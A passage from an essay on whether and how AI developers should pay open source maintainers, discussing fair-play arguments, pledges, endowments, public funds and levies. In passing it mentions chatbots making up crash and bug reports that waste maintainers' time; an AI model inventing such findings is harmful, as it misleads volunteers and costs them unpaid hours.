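A much larger sum may become available. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would set aside 5% of its shares for a new Public Benefit Fund, if its stockholders approve. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) adds that the board may put in another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. The initial 5% is worth $5 billion for every $100 billion of Anthropic's value, about 900 times the company's $5.5 million in cash gifts to open source.

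Anthropic describes using the fund for large donations to traditional non-profits, payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers who lose out because of AI. It does not mention open source among these uses. The fund could still support open source, since the Python and Apache foundations are charities. But the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic will decide whether it does.

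Anthropic's reasoning also suggests why open source might miss out. Anthropic keeps work that has both a public benefit and "for-profit value" inside the company, citing discounts for non-profits as an example. OSS Scanner also fits that description. If Anthropic sees open source as something its business needs anyway, support will have to come from the ordinary budget and compete with other spending.

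### Whether the motive matters

Much of this giving makes commercial sense. Anthropic says the roughly 1,000 open source projects it scanned underpin "much of our own infrastructure".

Anthropic would therefore have good reason to fix them even if it felt no duty to anyone. This is enlightened self-interest, or helping others because it benefits you in the long run. Haack looks after the flowers in the courtyard for the same reason.

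A less flattering reading is that the gifts are meant to win goodwill among programmers, who choose which AI tools their employers pay for, and to make a compulsory levy look unnecessary. Both readings can be true of the same gift, and outsiders can rarely tell what motivated it.

For most kinds of debt, the debtor's motive makes no difference. A borrower who repays a loan only to protect her credit rating has still repaid it. The shipowner in the Minnesota dock case had to pay for the damage whether or not he was sorry. The farmers who stand guard have likewise done their part, whatever their motive.

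Gratitude is different, because thanks that serve mainly as an advertisement aren't worth much. If an AI developer owes the date library's author only gratitude, a free trial of its product is a poor way to show it.

The benefit a donor gets back matters more than its motive. A benefit that only the donor gets should be subtracted from its contribution, but a benefit shared with all users should not. For example, if a firm pays a village football club $50,000 to put its logo on the shirts, and the advertising is worth $50,000, the firm has bought advertising at a fair price and has not helped maintain the pitch. If it instead spends the money repairing the pitch because its own staff play there, everyone else who plays also benefits, and the club no longer has to pay for the repair.

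By this test, almost all of the money for PyPI's security counts. Most of OpenAI's $600,000 counts too, after deducting whatever the board seat is worth to OpenAI. A subscription offer that brings in enough paying customers to cover its cost counts for little or nothing.

Companies that give out of self-interest also direct their money differently than they would if they were repaying a debt. They favour software they run and faults that could embarrass them, and they can stop giving when they find a replacement. Under fair play, a company that stops using a project no longer owes a share of its future upkeep, but it still has to make good any damage it has already done. A debt is also owed to particular people, so Anthropic's gift to the Python Software Foundation, however generous, does not compensate a volunteer on another project who lost an evening to a crash that a chatbot made up.

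## How much would be owed, and to whom

A volunteer who spent an evening investigating a made-up crash can put a price on the lost time. It is much harder to say what an AI developer owes for running Linux, or for selling agents that install other people's packages. If the developer does owe something, the amount could depend on the value it received from the software, how much it used, what the software costs to maintain, the losses the developer caused, or what it can afford.

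### Five measures

Governments have long argued over the similar question of who should pay for climate change. According to *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action*, climate ethicists have largely converged on three principles: those who caused the problem should pay in proportion to their contribution, those who benefited should pay, and the wealthy should pay in proportion to their wealth. All three have counterparts in software.

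Gratitude can't turn the value someone has received into an amount owed, even though people who receive more usually have more to be thankful for. Klosko (1998), in *Fixed Content of Political Obligations*, argues that gratitude can create an obligation, but not one with definite content.

Value works better as an upper limit on what a firm owes. Klosko (2025), in *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, calls this the benefit condition, which says a demand is fair only if the person gets at least as much from other people's efforts as she has to give back. A firm that gains $30,000 a year from a library can't owe $40,000 a year for it.

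Fair play gives some support to charging by use, because Koltonski's version requires anyone who relies on a scheme to bear a proportional share of its members' sacrifices. AI developers could easily measure part of their use because, as Koren and colleagues point out, coding agents already identify the packages they import. The companies could collect audited counts and share subscription revenue with maintainers, much as Spotify does with musicians.

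Counts are a poor guide to the total, though. Tailwind CSS gets over 110 million installations a week. At one cent per installation, its users would together owe about $57 million a year for a toolkit that, after the January layoffs, had one engineer besides its owners. Counts can also miss software that a company values highly. *Accidental Spending* (Ronacher, 2024) gives the example of rrweb, a tool for recording and replaying what happens on a web page. It is at the core of a product made by Sentry, where Ronacher worked, but Sentry keeps its own copy, so rrweb doesn't appear among its dependencies.

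The cost of maintenance fits fair play best, because the principle is about sharing burdens and upkeep is the burden. It also limits what is owed, since once users have covered a library's upkeep, none of them owes more, however much they earn from it. Somebody still has to decide what upkeep includes. Security fixes clearly count and a feature that only one company wants does not, but many cases fall in between.

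Loss caused belongs to compensation, so a developer whose crawler runs up a $5,000 bandwidth bill owes $5,000, however much open source it uses.

Ability to pay doesn't by itself create a debt. A millionaire who has never eaten at a restaurant owes it nothing. Wealth may give a company a reason to help with something many people need, but the company could act on that reason by paying for vaccines instead of open source software. Among those who already owe something, ability to pay is a good reason to excuse students and ask large companies to cover their share.

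These measures can be used together. The total can be based on the cost of maintenance and divided according to use, with each share capped at the value received. Compensation for losses would be calculated separately.

### One company, six bills

The example here is an AI developer with 3,000 engineers and revenue of $17 billion a quarter. The revenue is Anthropic's for the three months to 30 September 2026, as reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The number of engineers is an assumption. It is a little over half of Anthropic's total staff at the end of September, which *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts at 5,300.

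The $2,000 per engineer is the yearly minimum that the Open Source Pledge, a group of companies that pay maintainers, asks of its members. The $160 is the AI developer's share of the cost of one false report in the earlier example of the student. The other rates and quantities in the table are invented for illustration.

| Rule | Measure | Assumptions | Bill for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 per engineer | Size of the company's technical staff | 3,000 engineers | $6 million |
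| 1% of revenue | Ability to pay, or very roughly value received | Four quarters like the third | $680 million |
| 1% of operating profit | Ability to pay | Four quarters like the third | Nothing |
| Equal share of maintainers' salaries | Cost of maintenance | 1,000 maintainers at $150,000 each; 50 companies share the cost | $3 million |
| One cent per package its agents install | Amount used | One billion installations | $10 million |
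| $160 per false report | Loss caused | 10,000 reports | $1.6 million |

Under the profit rule, Anthropic would owe nothing for that quarter because it had an operating loss of $567 million. In the quarter before, it had an operating profit of $974 million, 1% of which is $9.7 million. The later quarter's loss included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges and stock-based pay, Nolan reports, Anthropic had a margin of 15%, or about $2.6 billion, 1% of which is about $26 million. Under the stricter definition, then, a company could owe maintainers nothing partly because it had funded other causes.

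The revenue rule has the opposite fault, since the amount owed can rise much faster than the cost of maintenance. Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion a year earlier, so 1% of it would have risen from $14 million to $170 million a quarter, but the libraries it uses did not become twelve times as expensive to maintain. A bill of $680 million a year would pay the salaries of about 4,500 maintainers. It is also about 60% of the usual estimate of what all organisations together give to open source in cash.

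Ronacher stresses that counting engineers is practical because people inside and outside a company can both roughly check the number. But companies that earn a lot per engineer owe a much smaller share of their revenue. Sentry had about 135 engineers when it joined the pledge, so its minimum was $270,000, or up to 0.27% of its revenue of more than $100 million. Anthropic's revenue for the year to September was about $35 billion, so $6 million would be 0.017%, roughly a sixteenth of that share. As agents write more of a company's code, the number of engineers will also become a worse guide to how much software it uses.

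The salary rule has the strongest moral justification, but the amount each company would owe depends heavily on how many contribute. If five AI developers alone paid for the 1,000 maintainers, each would owe $30 million a year. If a thousand companies shared the cost, each would owe $150,000. Nobody has established how many maintainers the software needs or how many companies would pay.

This leaves each side free to choose the rule that suits it. An AI developer with an operating loss, for example, will probably prefer a rule based on profit, under which it might owe nothing. Climate negotiators do much the same. India has argued that countries still trying to grow can't be made to feel guilty about it, and Donald Trump appealed to fairness when he took the United States out of the Paris agreement.

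Anthropic's cash gifts to open source come to about $5.5 million, some of it spread over two years or more. That is close to what it would owe for one year at $2,000 per engineer and nearly twice the $3 million in the salary example, but only about three days of what it would owe under the revenue rule. OpenAI's published gifts come to about $3.1 million if it paid a fifth of the March security grant. By the measures with the best moral support, these sums are not obviously far too small. Even if the amount is right, though, the money could go to the wrong people.

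### Why not banks?

*Open-Source Software Creators*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that more than 90% of Fortune 500 companies use open source. A bank may run Linux on as many machines as an AI developer does and contribute just as little. If the bank owes nothing, it is hard to see why the AI developer should pay. Four differences between them might justify unequal treatment.

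The most obvious difference between AI developers and other users of open source software, such as banks, is training, since banks don't usually turn public code into a product that writes code. But training is a weak reason for them to pay, because it doesn't add to the work of maintaining the software. It does give authors a reason to ask AI developers in particular to credit them or to leave their code out of training, but neither is a request for money.

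The costs that AI developers impose on open source projects are a better reason, since a bank that installs PostgreSQL doesn't send its maintainers reports of bugs that don't exist or download the same manual thousands of times. But this reason applies equally to anyone who behaves this way, including a security firm that emails unchecked findings in bulk. It also limits the debt to the size of the loss, which is $1.6 million in the table.

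Companies that operate at a larger scale should pay more, but at the same rate as everyone else. A retailer with 100,000 servers should pay as much as an AI developer with 100,000 servers. The developer's agents also need a large supply of free packages, but cloud providers that sell hosted versions of open source databases rely on free software in a similar way.

Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it can afford to pay. A bank that makes tens of billions of dollars a year in profit can afford to pay too, so wealth does not distinguish AI developers from other rich companies.

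Many companies couldn't tell which of their products contained Log4j, but an AI developer can record every package its agent installs. It therefore has less excuse for not knowing whose work it relies on. That is a good reason to expect AI developers to act first, though not to pay at a higher rate.

So the parity objection defeats a special charge on AI developers for running open source software. They should still pay for losses they cause, just as a driver who breaks a fence must pay for it even if other drivers are careless too. The objection is also stronger for a library that hardly any user supports than for Linux, where many companies already share the work.

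### Who should receive the money

The Open Source Pledge tells companies to "pay" rather than "donate" because it regards payment as overdue. Yet it lets each company choose which maintainers or foundations to pay, and a company can't settle a debt to one maintainer by paying another. Ronacher likens the suggested amount to a tip, which fits the voluntary spirit better, but even a tip goes to the person who provided the service.

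Suppose the author of the date library handed it to two volunteers in 2020. Any gratitude for the original code is owed to her. A share of the upkeep costs is owed to the volunteers and any companies that help them. If a false report arrived in 2025, compensation is owed to whichever of them spent the evening on it. A single payment to "the project" would merge these separate claims.

AI developers have mostly favoured people who are active now. Willison (2026), in *Free Claude Max for (large project) open source maintainers*, quotes Anthropic's offer of free subscriptions, which required a commit, release or review within the past three months. Maintainers of less popular software that "the ecosystem quietly depends on" could also apply. The date library's author would not have qualified. Excluding her is reasonable if the offer is meant to support upkeep, which she no longer does, but it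 means the offer can't count as thanks to her.

Paying whoever is active is also risky, as the xz attacker showed. A foundation can check identities and keep accounts for projects that have no legal existence. Ronacher warns that many projects are run by individuals and are not ready to receive money. But a foundation is owed payment only for work it does itself, such as the Python Software Foundation's running of PyPI. Otherwise it holds money owed to others, and a gift it spends on a conference doesn't pay the people who review code.

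The public also has a claim when taxes help pay for a library's upkeep, because taxpayers then cover the share of any company that contributes nothing. Otherwise, paying the public is mainly a fallback for when nobody can identify the people who did the work.

It is harder to decide what past contributors are owed. Someone who answered strangers' questions for years and then quit, exhausted, seems more deserving than a newcomer who took over last month. Companies that relied on the library in those years may owe that person a share of the upkeep from that time. Anthropic, founded in 2021, can't owe a share of the upkeep for 2015, but it can credit earlier contributors and help preserve what they built by paying for present upkeep. Dividing $10,000 among 1,000 former contributors would give each of them $10, which might be less than the cost of sending it.

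An abandoned project has no upkeep to share, even if models have learned from its code. If agents still install it, the AI developer should stop them from doing so or help find a new maintainer. The developer owes this mainly to its customers, who would otherwise be running software that nobody repairs.

Some maintainers refuse money, and they may have good reasons. NBER describes a study of GitHub Sponsors, which lets people pay developers through the site, whose researchers concluded that financial rewards may discourage these developers instead of motivating them. A creditor can forgive a debt, so a company does nothing wrong by accepting a refusal. But one maintainer can't refuse on behalf of a colleague who needs the money, and refusing money doesn't give the company permission to waste the maintainers' time.

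### Whether the company can choose what to give

AI developers often give credits or staff time when maintainers might prefer cash. The philosophers Jiafeng Zhu and Brookes Brown think that people who owe something under fair play may choose the form of their return, a view Klosko considers in a 2025 reply. Zhu and Brown both use the example of John, who runs on paths that his neighbours clean every Saturday. He refuses to help clean, but every week he bakes them cakes, which they enjoy.

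Klosko has no objection to the cakes, but he requires a return to be roughly proportional to the sacrifices other people made. He thinks people judge this badly when their own interests are involved. Dolores dislikes driving, so she repays the neighbours who drive her children to school with a poem in their honour. She may sincerely think the poem took as much effort as the driving, and her neighbours may just as sincerely underrate it because they want another driver.

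Who decides what a person should contribute depends on the kind of benefit. At a potluck supper, a guest who would rather play the cello than bring a dish can ask the organisers, and if they say no, she can bring a dish or stay at home. A public radio station can't shut anyone out, so a listener asked for $10 a month may give less if he reasonably thinks the station is worth less to him. Klosko allows this even if the station would close if everyone did the same, because people can live without it.

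National defence is Klosko's main exception. A country needs it and can provide it only if people follow a common plan, so a conscript can't make documentaries about the army instead of serving for two years. Since both the conscript and the army may be biased, Klosko wants a democratic vote to settle what people must do. He favours a vote because it treats people equally, not because the majority is likely to be right.

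Most open source libraries are closest to public radio. Their maintainers can't withhold them, and companies could write or buy replacements. On Klosko's argument, an AI developer is therefore largely free to choose how it gives back. It has less freedom than a radio listener to choose how much it gives, because a company can estimate what replacing a library would cost, while the value of a radio programme is a matter of taste.

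Registries are more like the potluck, because they can slow down or block a heavy user. A registry can therefore insist on money and turn down credits. Encryption libraries that banks and hospitals can't do without are a little closer to national defence, and under Klosko's argument a legislature could set both the form and the amount of what is owed to them.

Someone who owes compensation has much less choice about how to repay. A person who breaks a neighbour's window can't give him a gift instead of paying for the repair unless he agrees, and a volunteer who lost three hours needn't accept three hours' use of a chatbot as compensation.

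Under fair play, credits can be a fair return, but their list price exaggerates the company's sacrifice. Anthropic capped its subscription offer at 10,000 people, so at the list price of $1,200 each, the gift could be worth up to $12 million, twice the bill at $2,000 per engineer. Its sacrifice should be measured by what it costs to serve those people, which Anthropic has not published. Klosko contrasts trees that need trimming once in ten years with defence, which never stops. Software upkeep never stops either, so six months of free access can't cover a continuing share.

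John's cakes also counted partly because his neighbours liked them. When someone advertised Anthropic's offer on a mailing list for open source developers, mirabilos (2026), in *Claude Max for Open Source Maintainers*, angrily compared it to six months of free heroin and said that using the model would contaminate their work. This is only one reply, and many maintainers use these tools gladly, but a company can't repay mirabilos with an offer like this.

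Contributing staff time is closer to sharing the maintenance work, provided that the project wants the help. The main difficulty is measuring it, because Google has not published the hours its staff contributed. About 19,000 Alphabet employees contributed in 2025. At $150,000 per full-time job, their work was worth about $12 million if each gave one day that year, and $570 million if each gave one day a week.

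Google's *Community feedback* (2026), a summary of an open meetup led by a Google employee, gives some idea of what maintainers want. Many of the maintainers there would appreciate consistent financial support, and they wanted to know in advance how much money would arrive and when. They distrusted payment by the number of pull requests or reviews, which people can easily inflate. One proposed alternative was to pay maintainers for reports on what they had achieved and planned to do next. Other ideas were to sell companies support contracts, which a purchasing department may find easier to approve than a sponsorship, and to pay for travel to conferences. Product credits are not among the ideas in the summary.

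Some requests would cost companies very little. Maintainers asked contributors, including AI agents, to follow each project's rules, and wanted to know why a contribution was made.

This was a single meeting, and people who attend a session on corporate support probably want more of it than most. The company that wrote the summary might itself have to pay, and it made no promises. Still, payment for reports suits a debt for upkeep well, because it depends on the work done and not the number of downloads. An AI developer that would rather give something else can ask first, as the cellist should.

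## Voluntary pledges, endowments and public funds

An AI developer that wants to pay for the upkeep of open source software has to find the maintainers, and it cannot be sure that other companies are paying too. Pledges, endowments and public funds each address part of this problem. In a pledge, companies publicly promise money. An endowment turns a gift into permanent income, and a public fund spends taxes, which are compulsory.

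### A pledge to pay per developer

Sentry, which sells software for tracking errors, launched the Open Source Pledge in October 2024. A company joins by paying maintainers or foundations at least $2,000 a year for each developer it employs. Open Source Pledge's *Join the Pledge* also requires the company to publish its number of developers and a list of its payments every year. Each company picks the recipients and pays them directly.

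Open Source Pledge counts only cash, and it excludes cloud credits, the wages of maintainers whom the company employs, and payments to projects whose trademark the company owns. A sponsor may get its logo on a website or an hour or two of advice in return, but any larger benefit disqualifies the payment. These rules would exclude most of what AI developers give, including Anthropic's credits and Google's staff time.

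In late November 2026, Open Source Pledge's *Member Companies* listed 37 members. They had paid $9.2 million since the pledge launched, half of it in the past year. Together they employ 807 developers, so they paid an average of about $5,700 per developer that year, nearly three times the pledge's minimum. Sentry, Posit, HeroDevs and CodeRabbit paid two thirds of the year's total.

No frontier AI developer is on the list. The closest is Astral, a maker of Python tools that OpenAI said in March it would buy. Astral has 16 developers and paid $44,000. If Anthropic has 3,000 engineers, as assumed earlier, its minimum would be $6 million a year, more than all 37 members paid together. Counting half of its two-year gift to the Python Software Foundation, Anthropic gave about $4.75 million in cash in the first year, enough to meet the minimum for 2,375 engineers. If it joined, it would have to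 meet the minimum every year and publish the figures.

In October 2026 Miricioiu (2026), in *We just gave a million dollars to Open Source maintainers*, announced that Sentry had raised its own budget from $750,000 to $1 million. Linuxiac's *Sentry Pledges $1 Million to Open Source Maintainers* (2026) gives the split:

| Route | Amount | How the money reaches projects |
|---|---|---|
| thanks.dev | $495,000 | The service finds a company's dependencies and divides the money among their maintainers |
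| Foundations and similar bodies | $305,000 | Sentry chooses them; the Python Software Foundation got most, $60,000 |
| ecosyste.ms Funds | $100,000 | The service supports important packages for a given programming language |
| Sentry's Syntax team | $100,000 | The team picks projects and people, with $5,000 each for FFmpeg and several others |

Spreading money this widely takes good records, and companies often don't have them. Vlad Miricioiu, who runs the Pledge, says in RedMonk's *Vlad Miricioiu on the Software Stewardship Lab* (2026) that companies kept asking him whom they should pay. When he scanned their software, he found gaps in the records. A program can contain another project in compiled form without that project appearing on any list. Sentry now works with researchers to find and pay the maintainers of such "phantom dependencies". Whitacre reports in *Another year, another $750,000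 to Open Source maintainers* (2026) that Sentry had already paid $15,000 to rrweb in 2025. Ronacher gave this recording tool as an example of software missing from Sentry's dependencies.

### Spending only the returns

The Open Source Endowment is an American charity that opened to the public in February 2026. It invests every donation and never spends the principal. According to its *Our Mission*, it has $777,000 from 117 donors, aims to earn 6 to 8% a year, and plans to spend 5%. That is about $39,000 a year, or about a quarter of a $150,000 salary for one maintainer.

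The Endowment's first grants were smaller still. In August 2026 it gave $2,500 each to ws, lxml, Serde and Expat, four libraries for handling live web connections and reading data files. The $10,000 came from the roughly $11,000 its investments had earned by the end of 2025.

Open Source Endowment's *Grants* explains how it chose the projects it funds. Its software collects public data on downloads and dependencies. For each group of programming languages it covers, the software picks out the roughly 1% of projects that account for about 99% of use, then ranks them by risk. Open Source Endowment's *Full Reference* lists the warning signs, which include few active maintainers, a history of security faults and little known funding. Staff check that a project wants the money, can legally receive it and has no company behind it, and the board approves the final list. Anyone can nominate a project,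 but the endowment uses nominations only to check whether the ranking has missed something.

A ranking like this might well have flagged xz while Lasse Collin maintained it alone. But a grant of $2,500, or even the $5,000 maximum, would not have paid for the second maintainer he needed.

The Endowment allows two kinds of grant, one for work that makes a project safer and one to thank people for decades of unpaid work. Someone like the author of the date library, who no longer maintains it, could in principle get the second kind, and few other schemes offer her anything.

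If the fund grew to $100 million and earned 4 to 5% a year, it could pay out $4 million to $5 million annually, enough for 27 to 33 maintainers at $150,000 each. Paying the 1,000 maintainers in the earlier example would require an endowment of $3 billion to $3.75 billion. If the donors instead spent the $100 million over ten years, they could pay about 67 maintainers, but only for those ten years.

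Those sums leave out inflation. If maintainers' pay rises by 2.5% a year, a fund that pays out 5% must earn 7.5% to keep funding the same amount of work, which is near the top of the range the Endowment hopes for. FOSS Force's *Can the Open Source Endowment Fix What Years of Neglect Broke?* argues that the model needs a great deal of capital to fund very little, and that a market downturn could delay grants. Both points are fair. In *Welcoming the Open Source Endowment*, Whitacre, who was then on its board, sees it as a long-term project in which successful programmers give back as university alumni do. But the comparison with Harvard offers little to a maintainer who is exhausted now, because Harvard's endowment took centuries to reach $57 billion.

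An endowment suits companies whose wealth is mostly in shares. The Open Source Endowment accepts shares in private companies and can hold them until they can be sold. Even if Anthropic were worth only $100 billion, the stock it plans to put into its Public Benefit Fund could pay for an endowment large enough to support 1,000 maintainers.

### Germany's agency and the European plan

The Sovereign Tech Agency belongs to the German government and pays for work on open source software that the public and the economy depend on. Its staff choose the projects and agree on the work with the maintainers. For example, it has paid maintainers of Log4j to work on the library, which the Apache Software Foundation cannot do under its own policy.

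Germany's draft budget for 2027 allocates the agency €27.4 million, about €370,000 less than the year before, according to *Kein Moos für Open Source* (Menhard, 2026). That is several times what all the Pledge's members paid in a year, but far less than the €481.4 million the federal administration spent on Microsoft licences in 2025. Jutta Horstmann of the Open Source Business Alliance, a trade association, told Menhard that the agency's latest grant of €223,680 to the PHP Foundation was laughable by comparison. Her association represents companies that would gain if the state bought more open source, but the figures come from the government. The German parliament was due to vote on the digital ministry's budget on 24 November, according to *Mehr Geld für digitalpolitische Vorhaben* (Hausding, 2026), so the final sum may differ.

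Campaigners want the European Union to copy the model. OpenForum Europe's *European Industry and Civil Society Call for Open Source Maintenance Funding* (2026) proposes a fund of at least €350 million, or €50 million a year, in the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. Its 50 signatories include Mercedes-Benz, Mozilla, Red Hat and GitHub, but not Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

In June 2026 the European Commission responded with an open source strategy. It proposes an "Open Source Maintenance Instrument" to pay for the upkeep and security of essential components. It also plans a list of critical dependencies to guide spending, and €2 billion for open source over seven years. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) compared the strategy with its own requests and counted its request for such a fund as met.

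The €2 billion is less certain than it sounds. According to Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026), the package's headline figures are mostly mobilisation targets, which can include money that the Commission hopes other investors will add. The OSI's comparison gives no separate sum for maintenance. In November the member states and the European Parliament were still working out their positions on the package's cloud and AI law. Ströbele Romero (2026) concluded in *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität* that the EU's open source plans needed to be more binding.

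Until the new instrument exists, the EU mainly supports open source through grants for new work. NLnet, a Dutch foundation, leads a group of non-profits that distributes some of this money to people building free software and other parts of a "digital commons" (NLnet, 2026).

Governments fund open source for their own reasons. The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) starts from the EU's reliance on foreign suppliers for over 80% of its digital products and services. A fund meant to reduce that reliance may favour software that replaces American products over a small maths library that everyone uses. And because anyone can use open source software, American AI developers also benefit when German taxpayers pay for work on Log4j.

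| | Open Source Pledge | Open Source Endowment | Sovereign Tech Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Companies that choose to join | Mostly individuals in the software industry | German taxpayers |
| Who chooses the projects | Each company | A published ranking, then the board | The agency's staff |
| Latest yearly amount | $4.6 million | $10,000 | €27.4 million, in the draft budget |
| What could cut it | A few large members leaving | A fall in the markets | A vote in parliament |

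### What the money does

Funding clearly produces work when it pays developers' salaries. The PHP Foundation raised $730,534 from 536 sponsors and donors in 2025 and paid 11 developers, according to OSS Funded's *IBM and Red Hat's $5B pledge, F-Droid funding, and OpenAI's OSS credits* (2026). The foundation says it helped write about 42% of the changes to PHP's core that year. We don't know how much of this work volunteers would have done anyway, but it is hard to believe they would have done all of it.

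The effects of public grants are harder to show. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund backed a security audit of the programming language Scala, which reported no critical or major faults and led to fixes for smaller ones. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the same money would have done more elsewhere. A good evaluation of the fund would compare the projects it supported with similar ones it turned down, and look at how quickly each fixed security faults over the next few years.

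Small donations have weaker effects. Payments through GitHub Sponsors have passed $100 million in total. GitHub's *$100 million for open source* reports over 70,000 recipients, so the average is at most about $1,400 each since the scheme began in 2019. *How to Not Get Rich* (Overney, Meinicke and colleagues, 2020) found 25,885 projects on GitHub that asked for donations, but no clear evidence that receiving them changed how active a project was, which is unsurprising for sums this small.

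Payment may also change what people do. *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source* (Conti, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) followed about 100,000 GitHub users and compared those who joined GitHub Sponsors with those who did not. People who signed up produced more after the scheme began, even though signing up brought no money by itself. Those who then received a sponsorship wrote as much code as before, but for a long time afterwards they started fewer new projects and did less of the work that helps other people, regardless of the amount they received. Overall, the researchers thought the scheme had probably increased output.

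Whether that is bad depends on what the sponsor wanted. A company that pays for the upkeep of a date library may be glad if its maintainer starts fewer new projects, but it should worry if the maintainer also stops answering questions, since that is part of upkeep. People also chose whether to join the scheme, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of money from differences between those who joined and those who didn't.

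Paying some contributors can discourage those who work for free. In 2006 supporters of Debian, a volunteer-maintained version of Linux, raised donations to pay two release managers for a month of full-time work each. Several unpaid developers objected and said they would do less. The release came out about four months late, though Debian had also missed release dates before anyone was paid.

Mellström and Johannesson (2008) offered some Swedes about $7 to become blood donors. Among women, 52% agreed without payment and 30% agreed when offered the money, but the share recovered when they could give the $7 to charity. Men's answers hardly changed. A fund could use the same remedy by letting maintainers pass a grant on to the project or to another maintainer. But $7 for giving blood is very different from a salary, so the study is not an argument against paying people who want to make a living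 from maintaining software.

### What sponsors get

A sponsor's money can also give it a say in the project. *What does open source sponsorship buy* (Robertson, 2026) compares seven organisations. The top sponsors of the PHP Foundation can get up to three board seats. At the OpenJS Foundation, which looks after JavaScript projects, the highest-paying members appoint directors, and the other members elect theirs. The web standards body W3C gives every member one vote, whatever it pays, and the Drupal Association's free membership comes with voting rights. Robertson found no votes for sale on WordPress's pages. Robertson worked for GoDaddy, a web hosting company, until July 2026 and used to be asked which projects it should fund.

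A sponsor's seat on a board is not necessarily bad. Sponsors often know the software well, and OpenAI filled its seat at the Rust Foundation with someone who maintains a Rust tool. The risk is greater when an organisation can't afford to lose a particular sponsor, because that sponsor has power even without a vote.

The Ruby community had this worry in 2025. Ruby Central, an American non-profit, runs the main package registry for the Ruby programming language. That year Sidekiq, a Ruby software company, withdrew its $250,000 a year in support to protest Ruby Central's choice of a conference speaker. Shopify, which builds much of its business on Ruby, remained a major sponsor. In September Ruby Central took control of the code for RubyGems and Bundler, the tools that install Ruby packages, and removed access for people who had maintained them for years.

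Ruby Central described this as a security measure. Joel Drapper, a Ruby developer, reported that Shopify had made its funding conditional on the change. A member of Ruby Central's board wrote that the organization had to tighten controls by a deadline or lose money it needed to keep the service running. In October the team that develops the Ruby language took over the code.

People still disagree about how much the money mattered. A sponsor that relies on a registry has good reason to ask for tight security, since attackers target people with access to popular packages. But a sponsor can make a reasonable request in a way that leaves the recipient no real choice. Sidekiq's withdrawal also put pressure on Ruby Central, from the opposite direction. Sentry has since raised its yearly gift to Ruby Central from $10,000 to $40,000, an increase that replaces about an eighth of what Sidekiq withdrew.

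The Open Source Endowment tries to avoid this problem by giving corporate donors no governing rights. Individuals who give $1,000 a year can advise the board and will later elect some directors, though the founder holds a seat for 15 years. The Pledge leaves each recipient to handle donor influence. An otherwise unpaid maintainer who gets $20,000 from a single AI developer may be more hesitant to reject its pull request than if the money had come in equal parts from forty companies.

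### Why most companies stay out

The Pledge's members have shown that companies can find and pay maintainers of obscure packages without a law requiring it. Zerodha (2025), an Indian stockbroker, paid over $823,000 in 2025, up from $239,600 the year before, much of it through its own fund, which supports projects around the world. The paperwork involved in paying hundreds of people small amounts used to deter companies, but services such as thanks.dev now handle most of it.

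The Pledge may also affect what companies owe. The fair play argument was weak partly because no project had told its large users what it expected of them. The Pledge states an expectation, with a figure and a public list of those who meet it, and its stated aim is to create a new norm. If enough maintainers and companies come to accept that norm, a company that knows about it and pays nothing will be harder to defend. But the participating companies have only 807 developers in all, which is very far from a general understanding. The figure also comes from a group of companies that Sentry brought together, and maintainers have not agreed on it.

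Each company still gains by letting others pay. In the example of the ten firms and one library, a firm that pays $10,000 gets back only $3,000 in better upkeep, so membership has to be worth at least another $7,000 to it in other ways. For a company that sells tools to programmers, a reputation for paying maintainers may well be worth that much. Most of the Pledge's members are such companies. A bank gets no similar benefit from its depositors, because few of them have heard of any open source library.

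AI developers sell to programmers, so they have more to gain from joining than a bank does. But they can also get the goodwill by announcing their own gifts, which lets them count credits toward the total, choose the amount each year and avoid comparisons of how much they give per engineer. Private Packagist, a member, wrote when it joined that the Pledge "won't be the answer to open source sustainability".

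A conditional promise could do better. Suppose each of the ten firms signed a contract to pay $10,000 only if all ten signed. If any firm refused, nobody would pay, so each firm would be choosing between a gain of $20,000 and nothing, and would do best to sign. Such a deal would be worthwhile with as few as four firms, because each would get back $12,000 for its $10,000. The March 2026 security grant, which came from five corporate groups that may have paid equal shares, looks a little like this.

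The weakness is that a firm can stay out and still benefit. If nine firms went ahead without the tenth, the tenth would gain $27,000 and pay nothing, while each of the nine would gain $17,000. A handful of AI developers can notice who is missing, but nobody can keep track of the thousands of banks, retailers and software firms that install the same library.

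## Levies, usage fees and legal duties

A law could make every firm that uses an open source library pay, including firms that stay out of voluntary schemes. But forcing firms to pay needs a stronger reason than asking them to. Even if a firm's refusal to contribute is unfair, that alone doesn't justify a levy, just as a villager's unfair refusal to help with the tiger fence doesn't by itself entitle the others to take wood from his shed.

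### When companies may be made to pay

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who defend forcing people to contribute to a public good usually require that the good be important enough and that it be unreasonable to expect people to produce it without penalties. The burden of coercion counts against the scheme, and a fair democratic process has to settle disagreements about which goods are worth having.

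In the example of the ten firms and their $100,000 library, suppose nine of the managers would gladly pay $10,000 if they were sure their competitors were paying too, but each is afraid of being the only one. This is an assurance problem, and a law that makes everyone pay gives these managers what they already wanted. Package registries faced a similar problem. Sonatype's *From Abuse to Alignment* describes how the people who ran them feared a backlash if they talked about money, until they discussed it with each other and decided to speak publicly together.

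The tenth manager would rather keep the money while the other nine pay. The law leaves that firm $7,000 worse off than free riding would, but $20,000 better off than if nobody paid. Its objection amounts to asking to be the only firm excused, and the others needn't accept that. A firm that gains just $5,000 a year from the library has a better objection, because a flat charge of $10,000 would leave it worse off than having no scheme. A charge that rises with use would mostly resolve that objection.

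Preventing harm to outsiders is another reason for compulsion. John Stuart Mill thought that society may use force against someone only "to prevent harm to others", and copying code without paying harms nobody. According to the encyclopedia, this would also seem to rule out punishing tax evasion, so Mill's principle may be too strict. But a company that sells software with a known fault in one of its libraries puts other people's data at risk, and most of those people have never heard of the library. Even Mill could accept a duty to fix the fault. The same argument wouldn't justify charging the company for better documentation.

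Gratitude gives no support at all, since a payment made to avoid a fine isn't thanks.

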